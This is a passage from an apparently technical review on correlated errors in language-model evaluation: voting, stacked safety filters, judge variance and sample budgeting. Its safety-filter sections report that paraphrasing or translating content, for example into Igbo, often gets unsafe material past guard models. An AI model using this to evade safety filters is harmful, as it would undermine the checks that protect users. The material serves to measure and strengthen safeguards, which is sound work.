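More complex ways of combining the votes helped only a little. Kohli tried one method that infers each model's error rates from how the models agree, and another that gives more weight to models that did well on labelled items. The best result closed 10.5% of the gap between plain voting and independent voting. A third method, which also used the correlations between models, closed 20.6% on an additional test but did worse than plain voting on AlphaNLI. Reweighting the votes could not have helped on items that all nine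 models got wrong.

Kohli also reworded the instructions and reversed the order of the labels, and the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. These results show that the models' shared errors do not depend on one particular wording. But because all nine models received the same prompt in each run, the results do not show whether a panel would do better if each model received a different wording.

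Another option is to keep one model's majority vote but let a second model override it, which can correct a wrong answer or introduce an error. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts these corrections and errors separately for three open reasoning models on competition mathematics. A second model's answers could improve on a weaker model's vote, but the comparisons did not establish any advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

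## Missed unsafe content when a safety filter checks repeatedly

A safety filter that checks the same text several times can block it if any check flags it, so unsafe content gets through only when every check misses it. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with fixed rules, recommends using the strictest verdict when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Its example is a payment desk, where holding a legitimate transfer delays it by a day but releasing a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. If the checks voted instead, lenient ones could overrule the one that flagged the fraud.

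### How often every check misses

Suppose two checks miss unsafe content with probabilities p1 and p2, and φ is the correlation between their misses across unsafe items. Then

probability that both miss = p1 × p2 + φ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

If each check misses 10% of unsafe content and the misses are independent, both checks miss 1%. At φ = 0.6, both miss 6.4%, so the second check catches only 36% of what the first missed, instead of 90%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) use this formula in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and note that a positive correlation shrinks the benefit of a second check without removing it. Under this rule, an extra check can never increase the number of misses.

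The beta-binomial model used earlier for pass@k also applies to more than two checks, with a flag in place of a correct answer. At an average miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.7, two checks together miss 7.3% of unsafe content, five miss 5.0% and ten miss 3.8%. Five independent checks would miss only 0.001%, so assuming independence would understate the miss rate for five checks by a factor of about 5,000.

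Rewording the filter's instructions helps only if it makes the checks less correlated or more accurate. If it lowered the correlation φ from 0.7 to 0.6, two checks would together miss 6.4% of unsafe content instead of 7.3%.

### The cost in false alarms

The same rule also raises the false alarm rate. If five independent checks each flag 1% of harmless content, 4.9% of it will get at least one flag. Correlation lowers this figure because the checks tend to flag the same harmless texts. The table compares blocking rules for five checks, each of which misses 10% of unsafe content and flags 1% of harmless content. The correlated columns use the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.7 for both kinds of content, although the two correlations may differ.

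| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Block if any of five flags | 0.001% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Block if at least two flag | 0.05% | 7.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Block if a majority flags | 0.9% | 9.5% | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Requiring two flags would nearly eliminate both missed unsafe content and false flags if the checks were independent. When checks are correlated, any rule that reduces one kind of error increases the other, and a majority vote of five checks performs almost the same as a single check.

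The rules differ most on texts that the filter flags only some of the time. If each check has a 30% chance of flagging a text, at least one of five checks will flag it 83% of the time, but a majority will flag it only 16% of the time. Blocking on any flag therefore catches many more of these texts when they are unsafe, but it also blocks many more that are harmless.

The number of false alarms per unsafe request caught also depends on how rare unsafe content is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are unsafe. A single check misses 10 of them and blocks about 1,000 harmless requests. Five correlated checks that block a request if any of them flags it miss 5 and block about 1,700 harmless requests. That is about 140 more false alarms for each extra unsafe request caught.

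### How often current filters miss the same content

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested filters on 1,100 clearly unsafe requests and 300 clearly harmless ones. It ran most filters five times, at a temperature of zero where the provider allowed it. The most accurate was Qwen3Guard 8B, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. It caught 94.9% of the unsafe requests, and this rate varied by at most a tenth of a percentage point across the five runs.

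If each request had independently had a 5% chance of being missed in each run, the miss rate would typically have varied by about 0.7 percentage points between runs. Qwen3Guard therefore almost certainly missed the same 56 or so requests each time, and blocking every request flagged in at least one of the five runs would have caught almost nothing more.

Adding a different filter would have helped more. Waibl and colleagues compared the five most accurate systems in pairs, counting the unsafe requests that one caught and the other missed. Together with the detection rates, these counts show how many requests both missed:

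| Pair of filters | Missed by each | Missed by both | Expected if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian | 56 and 76 | 47 | 4 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard | 56 and 78 | 44 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS 120B | 56 and 73 | 33 | 4 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3Guard and Ministral 3B | 56 and 77 | 31 | 4 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS 120B and Ministral 3B | 73 and 77 | 23 | 5 | 0.26 |

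GPT-OSS 120B and Ministral 3B are general-purpose models, and the other three are specialised filters. Together, the two general-purpose models missed fewer unsafe requests than any other pair, even though each was less accurate than Qwen3Guard. Blocking every request that either of them flagged would have wrongly blocked at most 2% of the harmless requests.

The best pair's measured advantage is probably somewhat exaggerated, because it was chosen from ten pairs using the same requests that measured their performance. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline content, on which the filters would probably raise more false alarms. Adding a second model may help less over time if, as Goel and colleagues found, models make more similar errors as they become more capable.

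Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a stack of seven safeguards and found that their misses were positively correlated. Much of the correlation arose because the same test cases were difficult for multiple safeguards.

Some checks return no usable verdict. OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS 20B failed to give one on about 276 of the 1,400 requests in an average run. Waibl and colleagues left these responses out of their rates, but a deployed filter must either block the request or let it through. *Hybrid AI Patterns* recommends treating a missing answer as the cautious outcome, which prevents some misses but turns every failed check on a harmless request into a false alarm.

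### Two runs of the same screening task

Repeated runs can have similar detection rates but miss different items. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 publication records twice, using the same procedure, to decide which were relevant to a literature review. The two runs missed 55 and 54 of the 316 relevant records, but they disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 records.

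This task has the same two kinds of error as a safety filter, although it is not a safety task. Both runs missed the same 40 relevant records, compared with about 9 expected if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.68.

Keeping every record that either run kept would have added 15 relevant records to the first run's 261 and 40 irrelevant records to its 232. The second run also missed most of the relevant records that the first run had missed.

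### Verdicts that change with the wording

Rewording might catch some of the content that a repeated check misses. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open filters by paraphrasing the model responses they judged. Depending on the filter, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict to safe for 36% to 75% of responses confidently scored as unsafe. Paraphrasing changed the verdict for fewer than 1% of responses confidently scored as safe.

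The second figure matters more for a filter that blocks a response if any check flags it. Most of the responses it covers were presumably harmless, so it suggests that checking paraphrases would add few false alarms. It also suggests that paraphrasing would rarely correct a confident miss, although Pinneri and Louizos do not report separate results for unsafe responses that the filters scored as safe.

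The first figure may include corrected false alarms as well as new misses, because some of the original verdicts were wrong. For instance, one filter scored "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as unsafe, and a paraphrase that changed such a verdict would correct a false alarm.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the filters to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. This reduced verdict changes in all six filters and improved the accuracy of five on a separate labelled test. Greater consistency makes repeated checks more redundant, but in most of these filters the individual checks also became more accurate. When the filters were instead trained towards the average score of the paraphrases, verdicts also became more consistent, but partly because scores shifted towards safe, and accuracy fell.

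A study of newer filters found that rewording had a smaller effect. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 filters that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, given the user's request. They reworded the request in English in six ways without changing the action. To measure how much verdicts vary even when the wording stays the same, they also made a version that differed only in its spaces.

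For the general-purpose models, rewording the request changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than changing only the spaces did. For ShieldAgent, which its developers trained for this task, the difference was 3.5 points. With GPT-OSS 120B, 12.7% of verdicts changed when only the spaces changed, and between 12.4% and 14.9% changed when the wording did. Rewording the request would therefore add little variety for that filter beyond what changing the spaces already produces.

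These figures probably understate the effect of rewording the content being judged, because the action and the agent's earlier steps stayed the same. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts even without the user's request, so its stability under rewording on this test shows only that its verdicts did not depend on the request.

Refusals of harmless requests can depend much more on the wording. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested requests for recommendations of doctors, nursing homes and other services. It reports no refusals for a wording that asked for a list, but two wordings framed around advice and trust drew refusals 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. Asking for advice is arguably a different task from asking for a list, so these are not pure paraphrases.

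Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, used closer rewordings, writing five variants of each of 2,000 harmless requests that resembled risky ones. They found cases where a model accepted one wording and refused a similar one. Their measures compare each refused prompt with the most similar accepted prompts, which shows that such contradictions happen but not what share of requests they affect.

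None of these studies measures how many more unsafe items a filter catches when it blocks every item flagged by at least one of several prompt wordings. The closest evidence is the proof-checking study from the previous section, where a combination of specialised prompts caught more flawed proofs than the strictest prompt alone but also rejected many correct proofs.

### Misses that depend on the language

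Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, tested filters on requests for articles that present false claims as fact. They collected 440 such requests, based on real false claims from eight regions, and translated them into eight languages. They then substituted names and places from countries around the world, which gave 83,660 prompts in each language. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged these shares as unsafe:

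| Language | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Urdu | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 46.7% |
| English | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 42.2% |
| French | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 33.8% |
| Farsi | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 9.1% |

Khan and colleagues attribute the filter's low flag rate of 9.1% on Igbo prompts to a probable lack of Igbo training data. Repeating the check does not change what the filter learned, so it cannot fix misses with this cause. If each check instead had an independent 9.1% chance of flagging an Igbo prompt, five checks would flag 38% of the prompts, about as many as a single check flags in French.

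The 83,660 prompts per language come from only 440 requests, so they carry less information than 83,660 independent prompts would. The measured gap between languages is more reliable, because every language used the same requests.

Checking an English translation alongside the original might help, but even in English Llama Guard 3 missed more than half of the prompts. Khan and colleagues note that many of the false claims fit none of the filter's harm categories. For example, a false statement about national employment figures doesn't defame anyone and isn't about how an election works. Translating or rewording such a claim would not bring it within the filter's definition of unsafe content.

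Demirkiran and Ernstberger also found that language mattered more than wording. They translated the users' requests into five languages, again leaving the agents' actions unchanged. Nemotron Nano 9B caught only 54% of unsafe actions when the request was in English, and 7.4 percentage points fewer when it was in Amharic. The strongest general-purpose models changed by about one point at most, and some mid-sized models blocked more harmless actions instead of missing more unsafe ones.

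The changes were concentrated in a few requests. On one request in Turkish, a specialised filter went from blocking 12% of the agent's steps to 92%. Such errors affect many steps of the same task at once, so the steps are not independent tests of the filter. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had 1,220 steps but only 58 requests, so they acknowledge that their intervals are probably too narrow. They suggest translating requests before checking them, but did not test this.

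### Changing the judge

Safety tests often use a language model as a judge to label responses as safe or unsafe. Messing studied why these labels vary, using the AILuminate safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Three judges labelled 141 responses from four models, with several wordings of the instructions and repeated runs. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and the judges disagreed mainly on borderline cases.

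The variance of the average safety score broke down as follows:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Wordings affecting judges differently | 12.4% |
| Wording on its own | Less than 0.5% |
| Repeated runs | Less than 0.5% |

The wording had almost no effect on average, but a given wording could make one judge stricter and another more lenient. The three sources that involve the judge account for 73% of the variance. Dropping any one judge from the analysis left their total between 68% and 83%, so no single unusual judge explains the result. Repeating or rewording the instructions for one judge does not reduce the largest source of variance.

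As in Messing's MMLU analysis, these are shares of the variance of an average, so although repeated runs account for a small share, a repeat could still change the verdict on a borderline response.

The breakdown also measures disagreement without showing which judge is right. A judge that flags more responses may catch more unsafe ones, raise more false alarms, or both. A panel that blocks a response when any judge flags it is at least as strict as its strictest judge.

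The first version of AILuminate combined several evaluator models. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that MLCommons chose the combination rule that labelled the fewest unsafe responses as safe and gave the most repeatable results. MLCommons keeps the rule secret so that developers cannot use it to get a perfect score. Messing notes that later versions use a single evaluator that always gives the same verdict on the same response. This makes the results repeatable, but checking a response again cannot catch unsafe content that the evaluator missed the first time.

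### What zero failures can rule out

Correlated results also affect tests that look for unsafe replies from a model. Suppose a tester collects 300 independent replies and finds none unsafe. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, so the tester can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. When no replies are unsafe, dividing 3 by the number of replies gives this upper limit approximately.

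Now suppose the 300 replies come from 30 requests, each in ten nearly identical wordings, and that the correlation between failures on different wordings of the same request is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8, or 8.2, so the replies are equivalent to about 37 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 8%.

This is an approximation. A beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives a limit of about 6%. If the replies in each group either all failed or all passed, the 300 replies would be equivalent to exactly 30 independent replies, and the limit would be 9.5%.

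When a test produces no failures, the tester cannot tell which of these figures is right, because estimating the correlation between failures requires some failures. The tester has to take the correlation from a similar test that did produce failures, or assume the worst case and count each group once.

Repeated replies to the same request vary more for some requests than for others. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 0, the label changed at least once in five runs for 5% to 12% of the requests, depending on the model. At a temperature of 1, it changed for 13% to 24%.

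On most requests, all five replies received the same label, so the repeats added little. Labels changed mainly where it was unclear what counted as harmful. They were least consistent on requests for copyrighted text, and none of the 15 requests about self-harm was classed as unstable.

Some of the label changes came from the judge rather than the model. For one model, 81 requests changed label at a temperature of zero, and for at least 9 of them the judge gave different labels to five identical replies. Across all temperatures, using only two categories, safe and unsafe, reduced the share of requests with a label change from 24.9% to between 11.4% and 17.8%, depending on how partial compliance was counted.

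Large groups of related prompts can waste many samples even when the correlation within each group is low. One part of *BELLS-O* tests filters on about 9,000 prompts derived from 11 requests. Waibl and colleagues report a design effect of about 53 for the unsafe prompts, so 5,300 of them would give about as much information as 100 independent prompts. With roughly 820 prompts per request, that design effect corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06 between prompts from the same request.

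Another part of the benchmark has nine versions of each of 620 unsafe requests. Its median design effect is 1.8, so its roughly 5,500 prompts provide about as much information as 3,100 independent ones. The correlation is about 0.1, higher than in the first set, but far less of the information is redundant because the groups are much smaller.

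## Dividing a fixed budget among questions, prompts and repeats

Two test sets of similar size can provide very different amounts of information, as the two parts of *BELLS-O* do. A small pilot can reveal this before the main test uses up the budget. The pilot measures how much results vary between items, wordings and repeats, and a short formula uses those measurements to project the error of any larger design.

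### Projecting the error of each design

In the pilot, every item appears in every wording, and the model answers each prompt at least twice. Thirty items in three wordings with two samples each take 180 samples, which are enough to estimate four variances:

- *Item variance*: some items are easier than others.
- *Wording variance*: some wordings score higher across all items.
- *Pairing variance*: a wording helps on some items and hurts on others.
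- *Repeat variance*: the same prompt produces both right and wrong answers.

If N items each appear in V wordings with R samples per prompt, then

variance of the average = item variance / N + wording variance / V + pairing variance / (NV) + repeat variance / (NVR)

This simplifies the projection Messing uses, which also has terms for temperatures, models and judges. More repeats shrink only the last term.

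The repeat variance is estimated as the average variance between samples of the same prompt. For the pairing variance, each prompt's remainder is its average score minus the averages of its item and its wording, plus the overall average. The estimate is the sum of the squared remainders divided by (N − 1)(V − 1), minus the repeat variance divided by R. The item variance is the variance of the items' averages, minus pairing variance / V and minus repeat variance / (VR). The wording variance is the variance of the wordings' averages, minus pairing variance / N and minus repeat variance / (NR). Software for mixed-effects models estimates all four variances at once.

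Here is an example with invented numbers. A model is right 70% of the time, and the item, wording, pairing and repeat variances are 0.1000, 0.0004, 0.0300 and 0.0796. The same-prompt correlation is then about 0.62 and the cross-prompt correlation about 0.48. These designs all use 1,200 samples:

| Items | Wordings | Samples per prompt | Projected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 12 | 4.2 points |
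| 100 | 12 | 1 | 3.4 points |
| 300 | 1 | 4 | 3.0 points |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 300 | 4 | 1 | 2.3 points |
| 1,200 | 4, with 300 items each | 1 | 1.7 points |

Using 1,200 items in one wording does slightly worse than using 300 items in four wordings each, because a single wording leaves an error of 2 points that adding items can't remove. The best design splits 1,200 items among the four wordings, with each item in only one, so the last two terms of the formula are both divided by 1,200. This follows the advice in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) to cover each source of variation widely instead of running every combination of a few items and prompts.

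A pilot this small measures some variances much better than others. With 30 items and two samples per prompt, chance alone would move each wording's average by about 4.8 points, while the real differences between wordings in the example are about 2 points. The estimated wording variance could easily come out as zero, which would not be good evidence that one wording is enough. The projections can still be good enough to choose between designs. In 1,000 simulated studies under Messing's default assumptions, they identified the most effective change to the design every time. The pilot has to include the prompts and judges that the full test might use, since it cannot measure variation from any it leaves out.

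### When a new question costs more than another sample

The table treats a new item as no more expensive than a repeat. Often it costs much more, because someone has to write the question and check the answer. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, apply a classical result from survey sampling to this problem. With one wording per item, the best number of samples per item is

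R = √( (1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new item / cost of a sample )

where ρ is the same-prompt correlation. To see why, multiply the variance by the total cost. The number of items cancels out, which leaves one term that grows in proportion to R and another that shrinks in proportion to 1/R. The product is smallest where the two are equal. If ρ is 0.5 and a new item costs as much as 25 samples, the best number is five samples per item. At ρ = 0.8 it is between two and three.

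If every item has its own wordings, a similar rule gives the number of repeats for each wording. The repeat variance divided by the variance between wordings of an item takes the place of (1 − ρ)/ρ, and the cost of a new wording takes the place of the cost of a new item. If paraphrases are free, one sample of each is best. If a person has to check that each paraphrase keeps the same answer, it is worth sampling each one more than once.

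Zhou and colleagues measured the quantities in the first rule by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median ρ was 0.74, so even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Five runs per problem would be the best choice if a new problem cost about as much as 88 runs, but misjudging that cost does little harm. With five runs, the interval would be 1.3% wider than under the best design if a problem cost ten times as much, and 9% wider if it cost a tenth as much.

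They conclude that repeats are mainly useful for estimating ρ, which is impossible with one run, and that two or three runs are enough. A pilot of that size on half of the problems predicted the correlation on the other half to within about 0.1 on average. These runs used a temperature of 0.3, and repeats would probably be more useful at a higher one.

### How much better the guided designs did

Messing tested the procedure on MMLU by comparing three ways of using the same number of calls. One asked each question three times in a single wording. Another used a single wording and asked a new question with every call. The third started with a 30-question pilot and then followed the projections, adding new questions first and new wordings once the remaining 170 questions ran out.

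The design that repeated each call three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided design, depending on the budget. The design with one wording and no repeats stopped improving once it had used every question. At the larger budgets, the guided design had about half that design's error because it added wordings. Prompts explained a small share of the variance on MMLU, but that share was based on four wordings, so it understates the benefit of adding wordings to a design with only one.

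On the AILuminate safety benchmark, where the choice of judge caused most of the variance, the starting point was 141 responses with one prompt and one judge. Messing projected the error of 360 designs:

| Design | Cost | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer responses, more judges | Same | 9% |
| Three prompts, three judges | 9 times | 49% |
| Five prompts, three judges, eight repeats | 120 times | A further 5% |

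Nine times as many independent labels would have cut the error by 67%, and 120 times as many by 91%. The full design cuts it by much less because it uses the same responses and the same three judges as the design that costs nine times as much as the original. Messing projected these reductions from a fitted model and did not test them against correct labels. MLCommons, which publishes the benchmark, paid Messing's salary for the work.

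One such test used 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A single judge that rated answers from one to five agreed with the human vote 67.0% of the time. Averaging ratings across three judges and five prompts raised agreement to 72.5%. When the judges chose between the answers directly, the gain was smaller, from 68.3% to 69.6%.

Confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt became less reliable with more data, because they narrowed around that one judge's answer instead of the average over all the judges and prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, Messing's 95% intervals contained that average only 78% of the time.

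Other comparisons also favour variation over repetition, though by small margins. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4's agreement as a judge rose from 60.9% to 62.5% when the same budget went to varying the order of the options instead of to more repeats. It also describes an analysis in which going from one repeat to twenty raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

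### Goals that call for more repeats

*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) recommends many more repeats. For a budget of B samples, it suggests √(πB/8) items with √(8B/π) repeats each, or about 63 items with 160 repeats each for 10,000 samples. This would be very wasteful for estimating average accuracy, because at ρ = 0.5 those 10,000 samples would be about as informative as 125 independent ones.

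Nowak's goal is different, however. The analysis concerns how often a model departs from its own most common answer to a yes-or-no question. A single sample always agrees with itself, so with one sample per item every model looks perfectly consistent, however many items the test includes. With two samples of an item on which the model is evenly split, the estimate averages 25% instead of the true 50%. The expected squared error is at most

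1/(8 × items) + 1/(π × repeats) + 1/(2 × items × repeats)

The second term comes from this bias, and only more repeats reduce it. The bound assumes the bias is as large on every item as it would be if the model's answers were evenly split, so fewer repeats are enough when most answers are stable. Measuring consistency by counting matching pairs avoids this bias, even with two samples per item, so the rest of the budget can go on new items.

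Repeats also help measure accuracy on a fixed list of questions, but some questions need more of them than others. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, recommends Neyman allocation, another method from survey sampling. The evaluator first samples every question a few times, then divides the remaining samples among the questions in proportion to the standard deviation of each one's results. A question the model answers correctly half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one it answers correctly 90% of the time has 0.3, so they get further samples in the ratio five to three.

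The first stage needs enough samples per question. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, five samples will all be wrong 59% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the question gets no more samples.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) also divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%, and both methods used 1,100 outputs.

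### Stopping a vote early

Majority voting can save samples by stopping once the result is clear. The safest rule stops when the remaining votes cannot change the winner. *EMS* (2026) uses this rule for votes among several models. With 16 votes, the rule needs at least nine samples, even if they all agree.

Other rules carry a small risk of stopping too soon. Early-stopping self-consistency ends the vote when the last few answers all match. Adaptive consistency calculates the probability that the leading answer, with v1 votes, really is more common than the runner-up, with v2. If every split between them was equally likely beforehand, this is the probability that a Beta(v1 + 1, v2 + 1) variable exceeds one half. With a threshold of 95%, the vote stops at four votes to none (96.9%) or six votes to one (96.5%).

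Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, compared many such rules on the same answers from Qwen2.5 7B, with 80 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks:

| Rule | GSM8K: average samples | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH: average samples | MATH: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 votes | 16 | 88.8% | 16 | 73.8% |
| Always 8 votes | 8 | 88.8% | 8 | 70.0% |
| Stop when three in a row match | 4.3 | 88.8% | 6.0 | 73.8% |
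| Stop when two in a row match | 2.8 | 88.8% | 3.7 | 70.0% |

Early stopping saves least on hard questions, where the answers are scattered. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, measured how much computation adaptive consistency saved compared with taking 16 votes. For Llama 3.2 3B, it saved 49% on GSM8K but 7% on Omni-Math, a set of olympiad problems. For Gemma 3 4B, it saved 63% and 27%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points in these cases. Questions in a batch can share one budget. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes BlendASC, which gives more samples to the questions whose results are least certain.

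None of these rules can detect when the most common answer is wrong, and a wrong answer may win the vote quickly and by a clear margin. Liu and colleagues also let their rule decline to answer when the vote looks too close to settle within the budget. On MATH, their rule answered half of the questions and got 82.5% of those right. But the full vote would have been right on 26 of the 40 questions the rule declined, so this rule suits a system that can pass such questions to a person or a stronger model.

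### Dropping unfinished samples

A sample from a reasoning model can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so it also helps to abandon some samples partway through. In *DeepPrune*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 16 chains of reasoning for each of more than 100 problems with four models. Over 80% of the pairs of chains ended in the same answer, and 94.5% did for GLM-4.5-Air. The matching chains may still have been useful, because a vote depends on agreement and many of their answers were presumably correct.

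DeepPrune tries to predict whether two reasoning chains will reach the same answer from how they begin. Comparing embeddings of the first 700 tokens barely helped, ranking a matching pair above a non-matching one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A 4-billion-parameter model with no training on this task scored 66%. After training on pairs of unfinished chains, the same model reached 87% in its best configuration, though the paper's summary gives 71%.

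During generation, this judge compares each unfinished chain with samples from the existing groups. The chain joins the most similar group if the average score is above a threshold, and otherwise starts a new one. The method then completes at most 20 chains from the largest group and takes a vote over their answers. If every chain is in its own group, the judge has probably failed, and the method completes 32 chains instead.

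DeepPrune used 52.5% to 91.6% fewer tokens than a vote among 512 complete chains across eight combinations of model and benchmark, though the judge's computation offsets part of this saving. Accuracy fell by 2.0 and 3.1 points on graduate-level science questions. On competition mathematics, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 10, but each of those benchmarks has only 30 problems, so a single problem accounts for 3.3 points.

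Much of the saving may come from using fewer chains rather than from detecting duplicates. A vote among 20 ordinary chains would use about 96% fewer tokens than one among 512, and the accuracy of voting often levels off long before 512 samples. Tu and colleagues compare DeepPrune with the full vote and with pruning by confidence, but not with a smaller vote among ordinary chains.

Dropping apparent duplicates is riskier when a verifier will check the answers. In one test, only one chain from each group of apparent duplicates ran to the end. On the 2025 competition problems, lowering the similarity threshold from 0.63 to 0.5 cut the share of problems with at least one correct chain from 96.7% to 70%, because the judge had grouped correct chains with wrong ones.

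Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, drop reasoning chains that seem likely to fail, rather than ones that resemble each other. Their method, STOP, pauses 64 chains after 2,048 tokens. A small trained addition to the model scores each chain from the model's internal state, and only the eight with the best scores continue. To create the training labels, they completed each opening 32 times and counted how often the answer was correct.

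Pruning used 48% to 81% fewer tokens than finishing all 64 chains, and the scoring added less than 1% to the running time in the test. Picking eight chains at random would leave their average accuracy unchanged, so any improvement must come from the scores. With GPT-OSS 20B, the average accuracy of a chain rose from 71.0% to 75.4% on the 2025 competition problems, and voting accuracy rose from 84% to nearly 90% for the same amount of computation. The main tests covered models of up to 20 billion parameters. In a mathematics contest with 50 problems, GPT-OSS 120B scored 39 without pruning and 42 or 43 with it.

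### Many problems and one verifier

When a verifier is available and there are many problems to solve, the order of the attempts matters. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proposes *reset-and-discard*, in which the model tries every problem once, drops the ones it solves, and repeats this with the rest until the budget runs out.

Each failure makes it more likely that a problem is hard, so the next attempt should go to the problem with the fewest failures. Meir and colleagues prove that no other way of distributing independent attempts does better on average when nobody knows in advance which problems are hard. The result also holds for imperfect verifiers if their false negative and false positive rates add up to less than one.

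With a small Llama model on GSM8K, one round of reset-and-discard solved 81% of the problems, compared with 34% for the same number of attempts when the model worked on each problem until it was solved. On SWE-bench Lite, reset-and-discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to fix the same number of bugs.

That is a weak baseline, because it can use up the whole budget on one impossible problem. A better one gives each problem up to k attempts and stops at the first success. On average, it solves the same number of problems as k rounds of reset-and-discard and uses the same number of attempts. But with rounds, nobody has to choose k beforehand, and easy problems don't go untried if the budget runs out early.

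The analysis assumes a fixed prompt, but later rounds could use new wordings. New wordings would help in case A, where success depends on the wording, but not in case B.

### Advice by goal and what to report

| Goal | Where to spend the budget |
|---|---|
| Estimate accuracy on questions of this kind | New items first, spread over several wordings, with two samples per prompt in a pilot |
| Estimate accuracy on a fixed list of questions | Repeats, mostly on questions with varying results |
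| Estimate a score that depends on model judges | More judges before more repeats |
| Find correct answers with a verifier | One attempt at every unsolved item per round, with new wordings in later rounds |
| Choose an answer by vote | Samples until the leader is clear, then a different kind of prompt or a stronger model for close votes |
| Catch unsafe content | A different filter before another run of the same one, with harmless examples to measure false alarms |

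A published score should come with the numbers of items, variants and repeats, the same-prompt and cross-prompt correlations, and the rule that combined the samples. The rule matters because the same outputs can yield an average, a majority vote or a pass@k score. The report should also state whether the uncertainty interval applies to the tested items or to others of the same kind. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate.

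Published leaderboards have the same weakness. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, calculates its intervals from repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also included variation between tasks and between the programs that supply an agent's prompt and tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

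For the invented example, it would be enough to write, "We tested 300 items, each in the same four wordings, with one sample per prompt. A pilot of 180 samples gave a same-prompt correlation of 0.62 and a cross-prompt correlation of 0.48. The score is the average of all 1,200 samples, with a standard error of 2.3 points for new items and wordings."
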